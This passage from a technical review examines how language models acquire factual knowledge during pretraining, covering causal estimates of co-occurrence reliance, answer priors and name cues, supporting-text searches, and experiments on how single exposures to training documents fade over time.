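The same relation can show a strong effect under one hypothesis and almost none under another. For "capital of", the subject–object effect is 57.64 and the pattern–object effect is 0.41. This makes sense if the model takes its answer from the name of the city.

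The relations with strong subject–object effects also seem to be those in which the object that appears most often with the subject is usually correct. A product often appears with its manufacturer, and a capital with its country, but a person's name is less likely to appear most often with their birthplace, as the Obama example shows. We would therefore expect this pattern from a model that relies on co-occurrence, but a model that had learned the facts might produce a similar one if its correct answers count towards the effect. Subjects whose most frequent object is wrong provide a better test, because having learned Obama's birthplace cannot explain why a model answers Chicago.

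Elazar and colleagues offer their three explanations for small effects in discussing these differences. Each would need its own test.

If a model did not retain the facts about a relation, its accuracy on that relation should be low. The results for individual relations include effects but not accuracies, so they do not show whether accuracy was low for occupation or place of birth. Researchers could measure accuracy by relation at each of the saved RoBERTa checkpoints, which would also help to distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. However, poor retention explains a small exact-match effect more convincingly than a small subject–object effect, because a model that has lost a fact can still predict the object it associates most strongly with the subject. Forgetting could even make the model rely more on co-occurrence.

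Researchers could look for causes outside the three hypotheses by starting with the predictions that match none of the three shortcuts. If the model gives most people the same occupation, for example, it may have a default answer that differs from the most common object for any particular wording. It might also guess from the sound of a name. Researchers could then add each new cause to the graph and estimate its effect.

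Testing generalisation would require wordings that the training text never used for the fact. The model answers correctly in one such wording, "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton", but Edmonton and Alberta share 7,147 sentences, so co-occurrence could also explain the answer. The evidence would be stronger if the model also gave a different answer to an anti-pattern about Edmonton. Even then, the test would cover only generalisation across wordings, and the model's answer might still depend on the supporting text.

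### Unobserved confounding

These estimates can be interpreted causally only if the researchers have measured every confounder, an assumption statisticians call ignorability. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that backdoor adjustment cannot be used when the confounder is unobserved. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that ignorability is a strong assumption they cannot test, and call unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies".

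The fact itself may be such a confounder. Sentences stating that Apple makes Safari increase how often the two names co-occur, and may also teach the model the fact. In the matched pair, Apple is both the most frequent object and the correct one, while Google is neither. The researchers adjust for the co-occurrence count, which in their graph should block the influence of the fact. But the counts for Apple and Google fall in the same range, so the adjustment treats them as equal and can't separate the effect of being the most frequent object from the effect of being the correct one.

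A sensitivity analysis would estimate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the observed effect. If even a weak confounder would be enough, the causal conclusion would be fragile. Elazar and colleagues describe such an analysis but leave it to future work. They also suggest that retraining on altered text, as Zhang and colleagues did, could validate their exact-match results. Nadkarni and colleagues, who include Elazar, later classed the 2022 study as observational. They tested co-occurrence by retraining, as Oji and colleagues did with Persian text.

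### A cause computed from the confounder

Another problem is that the treatment and the confounder are computed from the same counts. The counts for all the objects determine which one is the subject's most frequent. If the researchers held all of these counts fixed, the most frequent object could not change, and there would be nothing to compare.

Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, analyse this kind of problem. In one of their examples, researchers study how genetic variants affect disease and use the same variants to infer ancestry, which is a confounder. Ordinary causal estimation requires positivity, meaning that every treatment value is possible at every confounder value that occurs. Positivity fails if the variants completely determine the ancestry estimate. Puli and colleagues show that researchers can still estimate the effect of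 some summary of the variables if that summary varies enough when the confounder stays fixed, a condition they call functional positivity.

Elazar and colleagues' ranges help to meet this condition, since an object that shares 101 to 1,000 sentences with the subject may or may not be the subject's most frequent one. However, cases in the same range can have very different counts. Paris shares about ten times as many sentences with France as with Germany, but both counts fall in the range above 1,000. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of being the most frequent object with the effect of appearing with the subject far more often. Narrower ranges would reduce this error, but fewer of them would contain both kinds of object.

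It is also unclear what change to the corpus the estimated effect describes. Adding 14 sentences about Google would be enough to make Google the most frequent object for Safari, whereas making Germany the most frequent object for Paris would take 28,494 more sentences about Germany. The study treats both as the same intervention, although a model would presumably respond much more to the larger one.

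The cases are not independent either. Causal studies of this type usually assume that the treatment of one case does not affect the outcome of another. Here, each subject has only one most frequent object, and the model gives only one answer. Making Google the most frequent object for Safari would therefore also change the treatment of the Apple case, and perhaps its outcome.

### What an effect of 18.54 means

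Elazar and colleagues interpret the BERT-base result to mean that the model bases 18.54% of its predictions on the object that appears most often with the subject. This does not follow, even without confounding.

Suppose a model completes 25% of the prompts with the most frequent object and 6.46% with the next most frequent. Without weighting by counts, the difference is 18.54 points. The difference would be the same if the figures were 50% and 31.46%, although the model would then choose one of the two objects for more than 80% of the prompts.

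Tian and Pearl derive limits on the share of cases in which a cause makes the difference to the outcome. The lower limit is the average effect. The upper limit is the rate of the outcome with the cause or the rate of its absence without the cause, whichever is smaller. In the example with 25% and 6.46%, the share lies between 18.54% and 25%. With 50% and 31.46%, it lies between 18.54% and 50%. The share equals the average effect only if the cause never prevents the outcome, which here means that making an object more frequent never stops the model from predicting it. This is plausible, but the study does not test it.

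The percentage also applies only to the study's prompts. These include anti-patterns that the researchers wrote to expose reliance on co-occurrence, and the model had to choose from a limited list of objects. A different mix of relations would give a different average.

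## Correct answers that come from priors, names and prompts

Elazar and colleagues tested three shortcuts, two of them based on co-occurrence, but a model can also answer correctly in ways they did not test. It may default to one answer for a type of question, guess from the form of a name, or respond to a particular wording. Each of these raises b, the chance of a correct answer without the supporting text, and so reduces the per-fact effect. Most controls for these explanations need only the trained model and a changed set of questions.

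### Common answers

An answer prior is a default answer to a kind of question. It can produce many correct answers if a few objects account for most of the facts. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined how far this explains BERT-large's score on LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' set of probes. They made a second set, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but makes every object of a relation the correct answer equally often. The table gives averages over the relations.

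| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose correct answer is the most common one | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Questions to which the model gives its most common prediction | 31.09% | 27.12% |
| Accuracy | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The correct answers are spread far more evenly in WIKI-UNI, but the model's predictions are almost as concentrated as before. This is strong evidence of an answer prior. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because a balanced set contains more rare objects, and the model may have learned fewer facts about them.

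A majority baseline, which always gives the most common correct answer, would score 22.04% on LAMA and 1.68% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large beats it by about 8 percentage points on LAMA and 15 on WIKI-UNI, so its WIKI-UNI score, although lower, is better evidence that the model uses the subject. Petroni and colleagues had included a similar baseline. But a majority baseline cannot identify which facts a model knows, because a model may have retained that someone was born in London and also have London as its default answer.

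As another control, Cao and colleagues hid the subject's name in prompts such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". In more than half of the relations in WIKI-UNI, how often the model predicted each answer had a correlation above 0.6 with how often it did so for the full prompts. Cao and colleagues describe this behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the subject has only a moderate influence. But a model could predict London equally often with and without names and still assign it to the right people when given the names. A particular fact can be tested by hiding its subject. If the model still gives the correct object, its correct answer to the full prompt is little evidence of recall.

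### Guesses from names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT-base for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly answered French for Jean Marais, but answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis. These errors suggest that the model was guessing from the names.

To measure how much such names help, the researchers removed questions from LAMA with two filters. The first deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applied to questions about people. The researchers asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among the top three predictions. BERT-base's accuracy fell from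 29.2% to 22.3% with the first filter, and to 20.2% with both.

The names probably account for most of BERT's 9-point fall in accuracy, rather than some other trait that made the deleted questions easier, such as the fame of their subjects. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-base that received, in place of each name, a list of numbers that a separate program had learned from Wikipedia to represent the person or thing. Its accuracy was 29.1% on all the questions and 28.2% after both filters. But the filters also delete facts that BERT may have retained, since many people with Italian names do speak Italian, so the 9-point fall does not measure the share of answers that BERT guessed.

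Overlapping names may also have affected the 2022 estimates for co-occurrence, which were highest for manufacturers. Every sentence that mentions the Fiat Multipla contains the word "Fiat". If Elazar and colleagues kept such questions, a model that copied the answer from the product's name would have seemed to rely on co-occurrence.

Saynova and colleagues used invented names as a control, because a model cannot have memorised facts about people who do not exist. They put the names into several wordings for each relation and kept the answers that a model gave consistently and that matched one known cue. This produced 8,352 prompt-answer pairs for GPT-2 XL and 9,224 for Llama 2 13B, a larger and newer model. These totals depend on how many names the researchers generated. The results show that models readily give confident answers without any knowledge of the subject, but not how often answers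 about real people arise the same way.

The result of such a test depends on the choice of name. Suppose a model says Enrico Fermi was born in Rome and gives the same answer for an invented Italian name. It may be using the sound of the name or an answer prior. If it also says Rome for an invented Korean name, an answer prior is more likely. Some retraining experiments also disguise names in the training text.

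### The right type of answer

A model can recognise that a question about citizenship needs a country as its answer without knowing which country is correct. This narrows the possible answers from the thousands of words in its vocabulary to about two hundred countries, so a lucky guess is much more likely.

Cao and colleagues (2021) tested separately whether examples help a model recognise the type of answer a question needs and whether they help it choose the correct answer of that type. They put ten example facts, such as Obama's birth in Hawaii, before each question. None of the examples contained the correct answer. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%, and in the relations that improved most, nearly all of the corrected answers had previously been of the wrong type. The researchers then ranked the correct answer only against others of its type. Its rank improved for 33% of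 questions, worsened for 31% and stayed the same for 35%. The examples helped the model recognise what type of answer to give, but not choose between answers of that type.

The same result shows that a model can answer incorrectly because it fails to recognise the type of answer required, even though it may have retained the fact. For some questions, the correct country must already have ranked above other countries but below a word that was not a country.

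Researchers can control for answer type by offering only answers of the right type, as Elazar and colleagues did, or false answers similar to the correct one, as Oji and colleagues did. A model might still choose the answer whose internal representation is most similar to the subject's. Elazar and colleagues attribute this explanation to earlier work by Dufter and others.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, made an early attempt to measure which words in a sentence a model uses. They took Wikipedia sentences that state facts and hid the object, as in "Columbus born between 25 August and 31 October 1451, died ___ was an Italian explorer". They then hid some of the remaining words as well and compared the predictions. BERT-base's accuracy changed as follows:

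| Additional words hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.23% |
| Random words | 26.71% |
| Words for the subject and relation | 22.05% |
| Words most strongly associated with the object | 19.68% |
| Words nearest to the object | 2.67% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models depend too little on the words that determine the fact. However, the nearest words often show what type of answer is needed. Without "died" and "was", a model may not recognise that the gap in the Columbus sentence requires a date. Hiding the subject may have a small effect because the rest of the sentence still identifies him.

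When the researchers compared these results with answers to reworded questions, they found that models did better on facts for which they had depended more on the subject and relation, and worse on those for which they had depended more on neighbouring words. For example, one model restored "England" in a sentence about the hamlet of Drayton mainly by using nearby words, but could not produce it when asked about Drayton in a short prompt.

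### The wording of the prompt

Cao and colleagues' 2021 study also gives an example of a prompt that scores well for the wrong reason. On questions about where a person worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" gave 11.01% accuracy, while "x was born in y" gave 40.25%, even though it is about birthplace. On average, prompts scored better when their predictions without a subject were closer to the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring prompt may therefore be picking the one whose answer prior best matches the dataset.

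Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, analyse prompting with a causal graph. The cause is the choice of model and the outcome is its score on a relation. They identify three biases, each of which corresponds to a backdoor path between the two:

- Prompt preference: common ways of writing influence both the training text and the researcher's prompts, and a model may do better on wordings that resemble its training text. BERT-large's accuracy on the languages people speak ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% across prompts with the same meaning.
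- Instance verbalisation: common ways of writing also influence what people call things. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". For each of four models, fewer than 40% of predictions on average stayed the same when the researchers used other names for the subject.
- Sample disparity: the training text and the questions may come from related sources. LAMA draws on facts that appear in Wikipedia, which is in BERT's training text but not in GPT-2's.

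Their correction is a backdoor adjustment that averages a model's score over several prompts and several names for each subject, giving them equal weight. They tested it by ranking eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking appeared in 5.5% of the trials when they chose one prompt and name at random each time, and in 68.5% when they used the averages.

Averaging over different wordings of a prompt makes comparisons between models much more stable, but the resulting ranking can still be wrong. A model that guesses nationality from names will probably do so in every wording, so averaging will not remove these guesses. Averaging also cannot separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training text, as each model comes with both.

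The evidence for sample disparity includes a small experiment on the influence of training text, which is what research on causal reliance studies. Cao and colleagues trained BERT-base further on 99,000 sentences. Its accuracy on LAMA was 30.54% when all the sentences came from general web text and 40.15% when all came from Wikipedia passages that accompany the LAMA facts. The model may have learned facts from these passages, but it may also have adapted to Wikipedia's style. More than half of this gain was present when only a fifth of the sentences came from Wikipedia, with accuracy at 35.77%. This suggests that some of the gain did not depend on learning particular facts, unless many of the passages supported the same facts.

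Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as confident only if it was among a model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the prompt. This excludes answers that depend on one wording, but a guess based on a name could still pass. They therefore also removed facts about obscure subjects and answers that matched a known cue. The remaining examples of recall covered 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. The researchers wanted clear examples rather than a complete count, so these numbers do not measure how much the models know.

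### Correct answers without matching text

Researchers can also check, without changing the questions, how often a model correctly answers those about facts that its training data does not support. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of four designs, with between 172 million and 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English Wikipedia. They counted a match for a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. They accepted alternative names, ignored capitalisation and reduced words to their basic forms.

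Researchers tested the models with BEAR, a set of multiple-choice factual probes. To test a model on the capital of Uganda, for example, a researcher gives it one complete sentence for each possible city and takes the most probable sentence as its answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 28.0% to 34.4%. On facts with at least 1,024 matches, accuracy was between 79.4% and 88.7%, with no consistent advantage for larger models. On facts with fewer matches, it was between 26.2% and 32.7%, and the larger version of each design did better than the smaller one.

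To describe how accuracy depends on frequency, Christoph and colleagues fitted the curve

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

where F is the probability of a correct answer and x is the number of matches. L₀ is an error rate that remains however often the fact appears, and α measures how quickly a model's errors decline with more matches. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88. For a fact with no matches, the curve therefore gives 1 − 0.88, or a 12% chance of a correct answer.

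This figure is approximate because the curve fits poorly in places. For the larger Llama model, which had the highest value of α, it predicts 62% accuracy at 1,000 matches and 78% at 100,000. The model correctly answered 85.4% of the facts with at least 1,024 matches. The curve also assigns the same 12% to all eight models, although the models may differ. On a larger version of BEAR, the corresponding figure was 8%.

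Christoph and colleagues offer three explanations for correct answers for which they found no matching text: their simple search may have missed supporting text, the model may have learned the answer from other facts, or it may have made an educated guess. Some answers must also be right by chance, since random guessing on a multiple-choice test with twenty options would be right 5% of the time.

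A correct answer might come from the model's tendency to give that answer whatever the subject, from clues in the subject's name, or from training text that the search missed. These explanations have very different implications for whether the model relies on facts it was trained on, but the study did not include the controls that would separate them. Hiding the subject would reveal the answers the model gives regardless of subject, and testing invented names would reveal some of the guesses based on names. Finding the missed text would require a better search of the training data.

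Christoph and colleagues could run another test with their saved checkpoints. They divided the training text into 42 parts and probed each model after every part, so they could measure accuracy on facts whose first match was still to come. This would estimate b at that stage of training, though the estimate would still include any facts whose supporting text the search had missed.

### How missed names make a fact look unsupported

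Wikipedia's article on the American football player Josh Allen contains the words "During his Buffalo tenure, he has led the team". A reader understands that "he" is Allen and that "Buffalo" and "the team" are the Buffalo Bills, but a search for the two full names would miss this sentence. If all the article's sentences about his team used similar wording, the search would find no evidence there that Allen plays for the Bills.

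A search that misses supporting text can make a model seem more accurate without such text than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds no match for 1,000 facts, but the training data does support 100 of them. If the model answers 60 of those 100 correctly and correctly guesses 63 (7%) of the other 900, it gets 123 right. Its accuracy without supporting text then appears to be about 12% rather than 7%, and nearly half of its correct answers concern facts that the training data supports.

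Adding more alternative names to the search does not solve the problem, because a name such as "Buffalo" may also mean the city or the animal. False matches can cause the opposite error by making a fact seem well supported. If the model then gets that fact wrong, researchers may conclude that it forgot something that was never in the text.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) addressed both errors by identifying the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of Wikipedia. The researchers combined the site's hyperlinks with two automatic methods. Entity linking uses context to decide which Buffalo a passage refers to, and coreference resolution connects words like "he" and "the team" to the names they stand for. The researchers applied these methods to whole articles before splitting them into training passages, so a passage that says only "Allen" can still be linked to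 the right person.

They compared this system with text searches for 1,000 people, places and things, using another language model to judge whether the passages were relevant. Their system found more relevant passages for 66.3% to 80.4% of the 1,000, depending on the search method. As the number of retrieved passages grew, more than 97% of its results remained relevant, compared with 84% for a search for the exact main name and 27% for one that ignored capital letters and accepted alternative names. Christoph and colleagues also ignored capitals and accepted alternative names, but they required both names to appear in one sentence, which should have excluded many false matches.

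The evidence is weaker for indirect mentions, which a text search is most likely to miss. Removing coreference resolution made little difference to the comparison. Gottesman and colleagues explain that, without seeing the earlier text, it is hard to judge whether a passage containing only "his" refers to the right person. Even a perfect search for passages that mention both subject and object would miss passages that mention only one, and some methods for tracing answers to training examples rank those passages as influential.

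The researchers also trained 12 models, with up to a billion parameters, on the annotated text and recorded which training step used each passage. Accuracy was more closely associated with the number of passages that mentioned both subject and answer than with Wikipedia page views. Page views are therefore a relatively rough guide to whether a model could have memorised a fact, which is how Saynova and colleagues used them.

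Among facts that appeared often, those the model answered correctly had a slightly larger share of passages that mentioned both subject and answer by name. This is only an association, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining.

Because each passage has a known position in training, the researchers could also follow facts from one checkpoint to the next. The largest model began to answer some rare facts correctly after seeing them in only 1 to 10 passages, and stopped answering some facts that had appeared in more than 1,000. The researchers describe these changes as learning and forgetting, but they count a fact as learned whenever the model answers correctly, so a change in its guesses would look the same as a change in what it knows. Repeating the probes at each checkpoint with the subject hidden would help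 to tell these apart.

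## How much one exposure changes a model, and how fast the change fades

Gottesman and colleagues tracked learning by checking whether answers were correct. Other researchers compare the probability a model assigns to a text before and after training on it. This measure is much more sensitive, because the probability can change slightly without changing any answer. But a model may also assign a higher probability to a sentence without being able to answer a question about it.

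A text's log-likelihood, in nats per token, is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. It is negative, and a value closer to zero means that the model predicts the text better. A gain of 1 nat per token makes each token about 2.72 times as probable on average, and a gain of 0.01 makes it about 1% more probable.

### Difference-in-differences

A model gets better at predicting almost all text as training goes on, so it may improve on a text for reasons other than having trained on it. Lesci and colleagues allow for this with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They measure how much the log-likelihood of the trained texts changes, then subtract the change for held-out texts, which the model never trains on:

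effect(g, c) = [Y(c, trained) − Y(g − 1, trained)] − [Y(c, held out) − Y(g − 1, held out)]

Here g is the training step that uses the texts, c is a later checkpoint, and Y is the average log-likelihood of a group of texts at a given step.

Suppose the trained texts go from −2.60 to −2.45 nats per token, while the held-out texts go from −2.50 to −2.40. The effect is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. Because the trained texts were harder to begin with, comparing only the final values would give −0.05 and wrongly suggest that training on them made the model worse at predicting them.

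The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the trained texts, its performance on them would have improved as much as its performance on the held-out texts. One group may be harder than the other, as long as the gap would have stayed the same. The assumption is plausible when developers shuffle their data, because the order in which the model sees the texts is then random. It could fail if later training text contained near-copies of the held-out texts but not of the trained ones. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

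Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers treated all the text used for training between two checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 passages from each group and compared them with 2,000 held-out passages.

Soon after exposure, the effect was larger for texts seen early in training. Its size followed the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights and fell over most of the run. On average, the effect shrank with further training and levelled off about 25,000 steps (roughly 50 billion tokens) after exposure. It was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model showed no detectable effect at later checkpoints. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that the results for the model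 with 410 million parameters predicted those for the largest one.

At the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent texts had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes a model learn more from new text but also overwrite more of what it learned before. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had found a related pattern with privacy attacks, which are used to infer whether a model was trained on a particular example. Image, speech and language models all became less vulnerable to these attacks on examples they had not seen recently.

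A small effect may have remained even where Lesci and colleagues detected none at the end of the first pass, because sampling only 100 passages makes the estimate for each group imprecise. The estimates may also miss some early forgetting, because the first checkpoint after an exposure can come almost 1,000 steps later.

### Invented passages in ongoing pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual passages step by step. They took checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and continued the original training with 120 invented passages added to some of the batches. A batch is the set of texts a model processes in one training step. GPT-4 wrote the passages in the style of encyclopedia articles. One describes the Zorgon–Calidus government of Mars, which reformed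 healthcare and opened embassies on the moons of Jupiter.

The researchers divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model saw each passage in the first group once, and each passage in the second group ten times, at intervals of 100 steps. For the third group, it saw ten paraphrases of each passage at the same intervals. Training then continued without the passages for another 1,500 steps.

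Each passage had fifteen test sentences, and the researchers measured the log-probability of the phrase that ends each one. Five sentences came word for word from the passage and tested memorisation. Another five paraphrased these and tested what Chang and colleagues call semantic generalisation. The last five tested compositional generalisation and were meant to require combining information from several sentences, but some of the published examples do not seem to. One says that the Zorgon–Calidus government sped up a transitional phase of Martian democracy, which a single sentence in the passage also states.

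The log-probability rose within a few steps of each exposure and then declined until the next one. The gain was largest for the original sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the compositional sentences. When the passage appeared in different wordings during training, the gap between original sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades before the next.

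The gain from each exposure did not grow as pretraining went on. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from an exposure than one trained on about 170 billion. However, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model.

All 120 passages went into training, so there were no similar untrained passages to compare them with. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model adapting to GPT-4's style or the general subject matter. Such adaptation is unlikely to explain the sudden jumps after each exposure to a passage, but it could contribute to the gains on paraphrases and compositional sentences.

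### The rate of decline and the limit on rare facts

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained t steps after its last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

where ℓ is the log-probability of the tested phrase and "before" refers to the last step before the model first saw the passage. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the whole gain has disappeared. They found that R fell approximately in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

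R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

With base-10 logarithms and a decay constant a of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting slows over time. Chang and colleagues' equation describes logarithmic decay, in which R eventually reaches zero. They call it a power law, but in a power law the logarithm of R would fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, and R would never reach zero.

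The table gives results for the larger model at the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens. The last two columns extend the fitted line to the point where none of the change remains. Chang and colleagues report these points as logarithms. The converted values in the table assume base 10, because natural logarithms would put them within a single training step.

| Test | Decay constant, same wording | Decay constant, varied wording | Tokens until total loss, same wording | Tokens until total loss, varied wording |
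|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 billion | 234 billion |
| Semantic generalisation | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion | 87 billion |
| Compositional generalisation | 0.20 | 0.15 | 209 billion | 759 billion |

Across the three checkpoints of this model, the decay constants ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. Repeating the same wording produced larger initial gains than varied wording on all the tests, but usually faster forgetting, so the two ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models. At the latest checkpoint, however, the compositional gains faded faster with varied wording, with a decay constant of 0.19 compared with 0.16.

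The interval over which a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact would limit which facts it can learn. If the fact reappears sooner, the gains accumulate until the model can state it. If it reappears later, each exposure starts again from nothing, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold and offer it as an explanation for models' poor knowledge of rare facts. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, for example, a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens could not accumulate gains for a fact that appears fewer than about 15 times at regular intervals.

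The evidence for a strict threshold is weak. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, so a threshold of 100 billion tokens extrapolates to about 16 times the range of their data. If the decline flattens before it reaches zero, even widely spaced exposures could add up. Lesci and colleagues' results suggest some flattening, as does an earlier experiment with a specially inserted batch of text, reported in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022). The share of the batch that the model could reproduce exactly fell quickly at first and then approached a stable level. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably depends on the type of fact, for instance on how many related facts appear in the data.

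When they also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated threshold for total loss of memorisation fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of about 37. Most of this difference arises because each step with the smaller batch processes only a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in training steps, the threshold fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. The researchers also reset part of the training algorithm's internal state in the small-batch runs, which made the first steps unstable and may have affected the comparison.

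Model size affected the rate of forgetting less consistently than it affected the initial gain. The smaller model's decay constants were mostly between 0.19 and 0.26, similar to the larger model's. But the estimated points at which it lost the whole gain were mostly earlier, at roughly 13 to 135 billion tokens for the two later checkpoints. This broadly agrees with Lesci and colleagues' finding that effects last longer in larger models.

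### A controlled comparison with real documents

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) provides the comparison texts that Chang and colleagues lacked. It uses OLMo 2 1B, a later model in the same family. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, this model has a second training stage of 50 billion tokens, in which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. The Allen Institute had published the resulting model and the order of its training data. Banaei and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the text segments with their own documents. The published model therefore shows what would have happened without those documents.

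They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matching the two in each pair for source, length and how well the model already predicted them. A coin flip decided which document to insert and which to hold out. The main results concern the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and a search found no passage of 40 or more words shared by either document and the earlier training data. The documents in these pairs were scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

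For each document d, Banaei and colleagues compared its log-likelihood L under the two models, and then compared the two documents in each pair:

gain(d) = L(d, new model) − L(d, published model)

effect = average of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out document)]

This is also a difference between differences, with two models taking the place of two points in time.

One exposure had an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). This means that tokens in an inserted document became about 2.2% more probable on average, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 10.2%. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if exposure had no effect. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that a single exposure changes a model's predictions.

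The effect of one exposure varies greatly between documents. Its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. When Banaei and colleagues tried to identify individual inserted documents, they found only 3.8% of them while allowing false alarms on 1% of the others. An effect on the group as a whole is easier to detect, and thirteen matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of doing so.

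The held-out documents also became more probable, although neither model had trained on them. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that inserted arXiv papers gained over their held-out partners. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the new model probably became better at predicting such papers in general. Banaei and colleagues could not completely rule out that differences in how the computers ran the two training runs contributed, but two published runs with the data in different orders differed by only 0.0001 on average.

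Without the held-out documents, the researchers would have estimated an effect about twice as large. Their result is also relevant to the explanation that small effects come from generalisation, since a model can learn to predict a text better from other texts of the same kind. But the model may have learned only style and vocabulary, so the result does not show that it inferred any fact in the held-out papers.

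### How the effect changes with delay

Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early in the stage had almost the same effect on the final model as those inserted late. The checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps show that two opposite trends had cancelled out, so from the final model alone they would have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21% remained at the end of training. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the peak was 0.0217, but 82% of it remained. Multiplying each peak by the share that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases. The early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was higher, but the model also had more training afterwards in which to forget them.

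Lesci and colleagues had instead found larger remaining effects for recent texts. They last measured these effects at step 95,000 of 143,000, when the learning rate was still well above its minimum, so new text could still have a large effect. The learning-rate schedule may explain the disagreement, but the studies also used different models and data.

The next table gives the average share of the peak effect that remained after different delays. For comparison, the last column extends Chang and colleagues' straight line, assuming that the gain disappears after 25,000 steps and is first measured 495 steps after exposure, the average delay in Banaei and colleagues' study.

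| Steps since exposure | Share of peak remaining | Share predicted by the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% |

The two experiments agree surprisingly closely, given that one tracked phrases from invented passages and the other tracked the full text of real documents. This suggests that the logarithmic decline continues well beyond the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues observed, but it is still unclear whether the decline reaches zero. The last measured share is slightly above the line, which could mean that forgetting levels off or could reflect the falling learning rate. The true peaks must have been higher than the measured ones, so the model had forgotten more than these percentages indicate.

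### How the effect changes with repetition

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times and compared each with a paper the model was never trained on. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Effect, nats per token | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 |
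| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 |

With 32 copies, each token was about twice as probable as without them. The spacing of the copies seemed to make little difference. The effect was 0.0802 for four copies spread over the training stage and 0.0757 for four copies placed within a span of 1% of that stage. These estimates come from about 100 pairs or fewer at each level of repetition, with only 40 for 32 copies.

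In Meeus and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a record had a much smaller effect when the training data also contained near-duplicates. One likely reason is that their models learned the records far more thoroughly, so further versions could improve that learning less. The proportional growth in the OLMo 2 experiment must also stop eventually, because no token can have a probability above 1.

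A score for correct answers can reach its limit well before the probability of the text stops rising. If a model begins to answer a question correctly after four exposures to a fact, each of the next 28 may raise the probability of the text without changing the answer.

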